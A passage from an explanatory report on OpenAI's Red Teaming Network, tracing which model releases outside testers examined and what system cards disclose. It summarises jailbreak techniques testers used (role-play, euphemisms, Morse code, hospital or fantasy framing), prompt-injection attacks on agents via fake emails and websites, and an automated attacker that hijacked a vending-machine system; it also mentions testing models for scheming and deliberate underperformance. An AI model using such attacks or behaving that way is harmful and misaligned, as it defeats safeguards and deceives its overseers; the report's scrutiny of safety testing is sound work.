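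People contributed to this research, but the paper doesn't show that any of them did so through the network. To produce goals for the jailbreak test, Beutel and colleagues started from thousands of prompts that human red teamers had written for a public dataset from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

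## Which releases has the network tested, and how much does the public record show?

OpenAI has confirmed that the network tested at least two releases: the image generator it added to GPT-4o in March 2025, and the video generator Sora 2 that September. It probably also used the network to test GPT-4o itself in 2024. For many other releases, OpenAI has described outside testers without explaining how it recruited them, so the network may have tested many of those releases or none.

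| Release | Date | Evidence that the network tested it |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | October 2023 | The timing all but rules it out |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | None known, and there was little time |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Strong circumstantial evidence |
| Sora | December 2024 | Unclear |
| Operator, o3-mini, deep research | January and February 2025 | One tester's employer links his work to the network |
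| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Unlikely, because OpenAI reused earlier attacks |
| 4o image generation | March 2025 | OpenAI names the network |
| Sora 2 | September 2025 | OpenAI names the network |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | April 2026 | OpenAI mentions no outside red teamers |

### The two confirmed uses

4o image generation lets people create photorealistic pictures and alter their own photographs inside ChatGPT. OpenAI writes in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that to test it, the company worked with "vetted external red teamers from our Red Teaming Network and Scale AI", a data-labelling company. The addendum doesn't give the number of testers from each.

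OpenAI's own staff tested the model first and used the results to choose topics for outside testers, who could also try jailbreaks. OpenAI then turned thousands of the outside testers' conversations into an automated test of how often the system avoided producing anything unsafe and how often it refused requests it should have accepted.

With only the filters that block prompts and finished images, the system avoided unsafe output 95.5% of the time and wrongly refused about 6% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the system avoided unsafe output 97.1% of the time but wrongly refused about 14% of acceptable ones.

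OpenAI also tested the full system on prompts that reflected real-world use. The system avoided unsafe output 93.2% of the time, less often than on the red teamers' conversations. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It may have tuned its safeguards to the red teamers' attacks, or the real-world set may contain more borderline requests. A good score on attacks that testers have already found is weak evidence of how the system handles other prompts.

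This test covered content rules, such as those on sexual images, violence and extremist propaganda. OpenAI ran no new evaluations for catastrophic risks because it judged that its earlier ones for GPT-4o were enough.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) credits "external testers from OpenAI's Red Team Network", presumably the Red Teaming Network. They tried to make the model produce forbidden videos, including sexual content, extremism, self-harm, gore and political persuasion. They also uploaded forbidden material, attempted jailbreaks, and tested the rules about young users and about copying real people's likenesses. OpenAI says their work helped it adjust its prompt filters, lists of blocked terms and classifier thresholds. The card's opening overview, however, mentions only "internal red teamers".

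OpenAI does not give the number of Sora 2 testers, their countries, the dates of their work or any examples of what they found. It disclosed more about the first Sora, though it did not identify those testers as network members. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. They found that prompts set in a hospital or a fantasy world weakened the safeguards against sexual content. They also learned to use the most worrying video they could get as the starting point for something worse.

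In both cards, OpenAI lists almost the same things it adjusted after testing: prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds. So by naming the network, OpenAI told the public who had tested Sora 2 but very little about what the testers had achieved.

### The case for GPT-4o

GPT-4o can take in speech, images and video and answer aloud. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on it. They spoke 45 languages between them.

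The testing had four phases. Ten testers had single exchanges with early versions that handled speech and text. Thirty then tested versions with image input and some safeguards, and 65 tested more complete versions with better safeguards. In the last phase, 65 testers held live conversations with near-final versions in the iPhone app, as a customer would. The four phases add up to 170 testers, so many people presumably took part in more than one.

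OpenAI does not name the network in its account of this testing, but a footnote lists the testers' "self-reported domains of expertise", which are the 26 fields from the 2023 call in the same order, from cognitive science to languages and linguistics. They include steganography, an odd specialism to seek in testers of a voice assistant. The word "self-reported" suggests that testers picked their fields from a form, and the simplest explanation is that this was the network's application form.

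OpenAI's 2025 report to the G7's Hiroshima process, which the OECD publishes, suggests the same. OpenAI answered a question about how it tests models by describing the network and linking to the network's page. The next paragraph of its answer gave the GPT-4o campaign as an example of "how we use red-teaming in practice".

This is still an inference. OpenAI may have used the same form for people it recruited in other ways, and it cited GPT-4o as an example of red teaming in general. Even if the inference is right, some of the 100 testers may have come from elsewhere. But it would be strange for OpenAI to set up a pool of experts in 26 fields and then, a few months later, find 100 people in the same 26 fields without drawing on that pool.

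The testing ran from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o's text and image abilities on 13 May, roughly ten weeks after the testing began and six weeks before it ended. The later testing could still inform the release of the new voice mode, which it included and which the public did not begin to receive until the end of July. In its report to the G7 process, OpenAI wrote that testers had access "for several months before deployment". That is fair for the voice mode but somewhat overstates how long testers had before the May release.

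OpenAI has published how it responded to one of the testers' findings, that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. The system card says OpenAI restricted the model to a few preset voices and built a classifier that cuts off an answer if the voice strays from the chosen one. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests, but it also ended some harmless conversations, especially in languages other than English.

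OpenAI also wrote that it was sharing the card, which describes this testing, "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House" from July 2023. It connected those commitments to publishing the card but not to the network.

### One tester's trail

Some evidence comes from outside OpenAI. In *Red Teaming GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini, and Deep Research*, the security consultancy ControlPlane describes its work and identifies its employee Torin van den Bulk as an external tester of all four products. The same sentence refers readers to the network but doesn't explicitly call him a member.

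If he was a network member, at least one member worked on three releases from early 2025 with no other known link to the network: Operator, which used a web browser on a person's behalf; o3-mini, a small reasoning model; and deep research, which searched the internet and wrote reports. ControlPlane describes attacks on Operator that used fake emails and malicious websites, on dummy systems where they could do no real harm.

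ControlPlane published the account to advertise its services and was careless with some details. It reports that attacks on deep research succeeded up to 10% of the time before OpenAI's fixes and never afterwards. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives the worst rate as 18.5% before the fixes and 2.6% after them, for a type of attack involving images. This is a reason to doubt ControlPlane's claims about its influence on OpenAI's launch decisions, but there is less reason to doubt that van den Bulk did the work, which ControlPlane says OpenAI has acknowledged in its system cards.

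OpenAI's descriptions of these campaigns leave unclear whether the testers belonged to the network. Deep research's testers got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms and Morse code, and one used the tool to find the communication channels of a group known for promoting violence. For o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) showed testers answers from three anonymous models side by side and asked which was safest. Testers judging their own conversations preferred o3-mini to GPT-4o 73% of the time, while other testers judging the same conversations preferred it 83% of the time. OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one answer had seemed unsafe.

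OpenAI reused some of these attacks for GPT-4.5, its largest language model when it came out in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) says it prioritized existing test sets "rather than direct human red teaming" because models still failed those sets often enough for them to be useful. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51% of the set made for o3-mini and 46% of the one made for deep research. Earlier in the same system card, OpenAI promised the results of "our external red teaming campaign".

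Network members may therefore have contributed to the assessment of GPT-4.5 without seeing it, if they wrote some of the old attacks. But old attacks are poor at revealing new kinds of failure. OpenAI did have outside organisations examine GPT-4.5. Apollo Research tested it for scheming, and METR had access to an earlier version for seven days. OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model, despite its size.

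### Releases that came too early

OpenAI opened applications to the network only the day before it announced DALL-E 3, so the outside testers mentioned in the model's system card did not come from the network. Some of them may have joined later.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, seven weeks after applications to the network opened. A few early recruits could have tested the model, but there is no known evidence that any did.

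### What has happened since

No second round of applications is known, and in November 2026 the network's page still had a notice that the first had closed. OpenAI may have added members privately. It has at least kept a formal role for them in its usage policies, where it forbids people to circumvent its safeguards without its support and gives "domain experts in our Red Teaming Network" as its example of people who have that support.

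The public record shows less about recent releases. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 does not mention the network or any external red teamers. The network had tested an earlier OpenAI image generator the year before. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used prompts designed to break its rules, an automated grader, and one bioweapons expert, who checked whether pictures such as infographics could help a beginner make something dangerous. The expert found that a few could, and OpenAI added stricter biological safeguards. OpenAI did not say whether the expert was an employee, an outside contractor or a member of the network.

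OpenAI reports results for its flagship GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from "adversarial human red-teaming", and the system card mentions "internal and external jailbreak testing". Those phrases could equally refer to work by network members or by a hired security firm.

OpenAI now has many other ways to get its models tested. When it described its outside testing at length in November 2025, it focused on third-party assessors and did not name the network. For GPT-5, these assessors had examined long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning, and cyberattacks. Some tested versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's reasoning, which helps reveal whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

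OpenAI had also asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and to score how much the answers would help a novice. This is close to what the 2023 call invited experts to do. OpenAI may well have found the panel through the network, but it did not say so.

Several other channels are open to people or organisations outside the network:

- In August 2024 OpenAI signed agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes to collaborate on research and testing.
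- OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply to study new models before release. Applications closed on 10 January 2025, and OpenAI said the scheme did not replace its red teaming.
- That same month, OpenAI put a near-final version of o3-mini in a public arena run by the security company Gray Swan, where anyone could try to jailbreak it. On average, 3.6% of attacks worked.
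- In April 2026 it offered $25,000 for one prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer five forbidden biology questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).
- It planned to hire red-teaming organisations to look for cyber risks, as ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported.

Much of the testing for the most dangerous abilities now seems to go to specialist organisations, which have their own staff, methods and reputations. This is probably an improvement, since an expert with ten hours a year cannot run a long study of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The shift would also explain why both confirmed uses of the network involved images and video, where people with varied backgrounds and languages can find many problems in a short time.

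### An automated competitor

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*, published in July 2026, introduced a model that is trained to attack other models and now does some of the network's work. OpenAI built it because human red teaming takes a lot of time and "cannot generate the volume and diversity of adversarial data" needed for training.

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions and that OpenAI's automated attackers had also attempted in 2024. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

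GPT-Red and human red teamers attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans. GPT-Red also broke into the system running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

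That is a very large advantage, but success on this task was easy to check by seeing whether the price had changed. A lawyer or child-safety expert in the network has to judge whether an answer is harmful, which the comparison did not test. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red. Because OpenAI does not share GPT-Red outside the company, the attacks count as internal testing.

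### How outsiders have judged the record

Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments. They asked three yes-or-no questions about red teaming: whether a company did it internally, whether it did it externally, and whether its testing covered all the listed risks. OpenAI passed all three, and Anthropic was the only other company to pass the third.

The result is weak evidence about the network. Wang and colleagues attribute OpenAI's point for coverage to its red-teaming exercises. A company could earn the point for external testing by documenting any suitable use of outsiders, even without a standing pool. They also stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, before either confirmed use of the network.

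They acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without getting credit, because they scored only public disclosures. Undeserved credit is just as serious a problem, because a yes-or-no score gives a company the same point for a thorough campaign as for a modest one that it describes well.

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for proof when they obtain such promises. Companies might, for example, report after six months what they had done about each promise and whether they had done anything they would not have done without it. For the network, a useful report would give the number of members, the releases they tested, and the serious problems they found that OpenAI had not fixed by launch. OpenAI could publish this information without explaining how to carry out any attack.

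Asked in the G7 questionnaire how testing affects what it does about risks, OpenAI replied that red-team findings "often lead to downstream mitigation efforts", such as retraining a model or adding safeguards to a product. It did not say how often they do, or what happens to the other findings.
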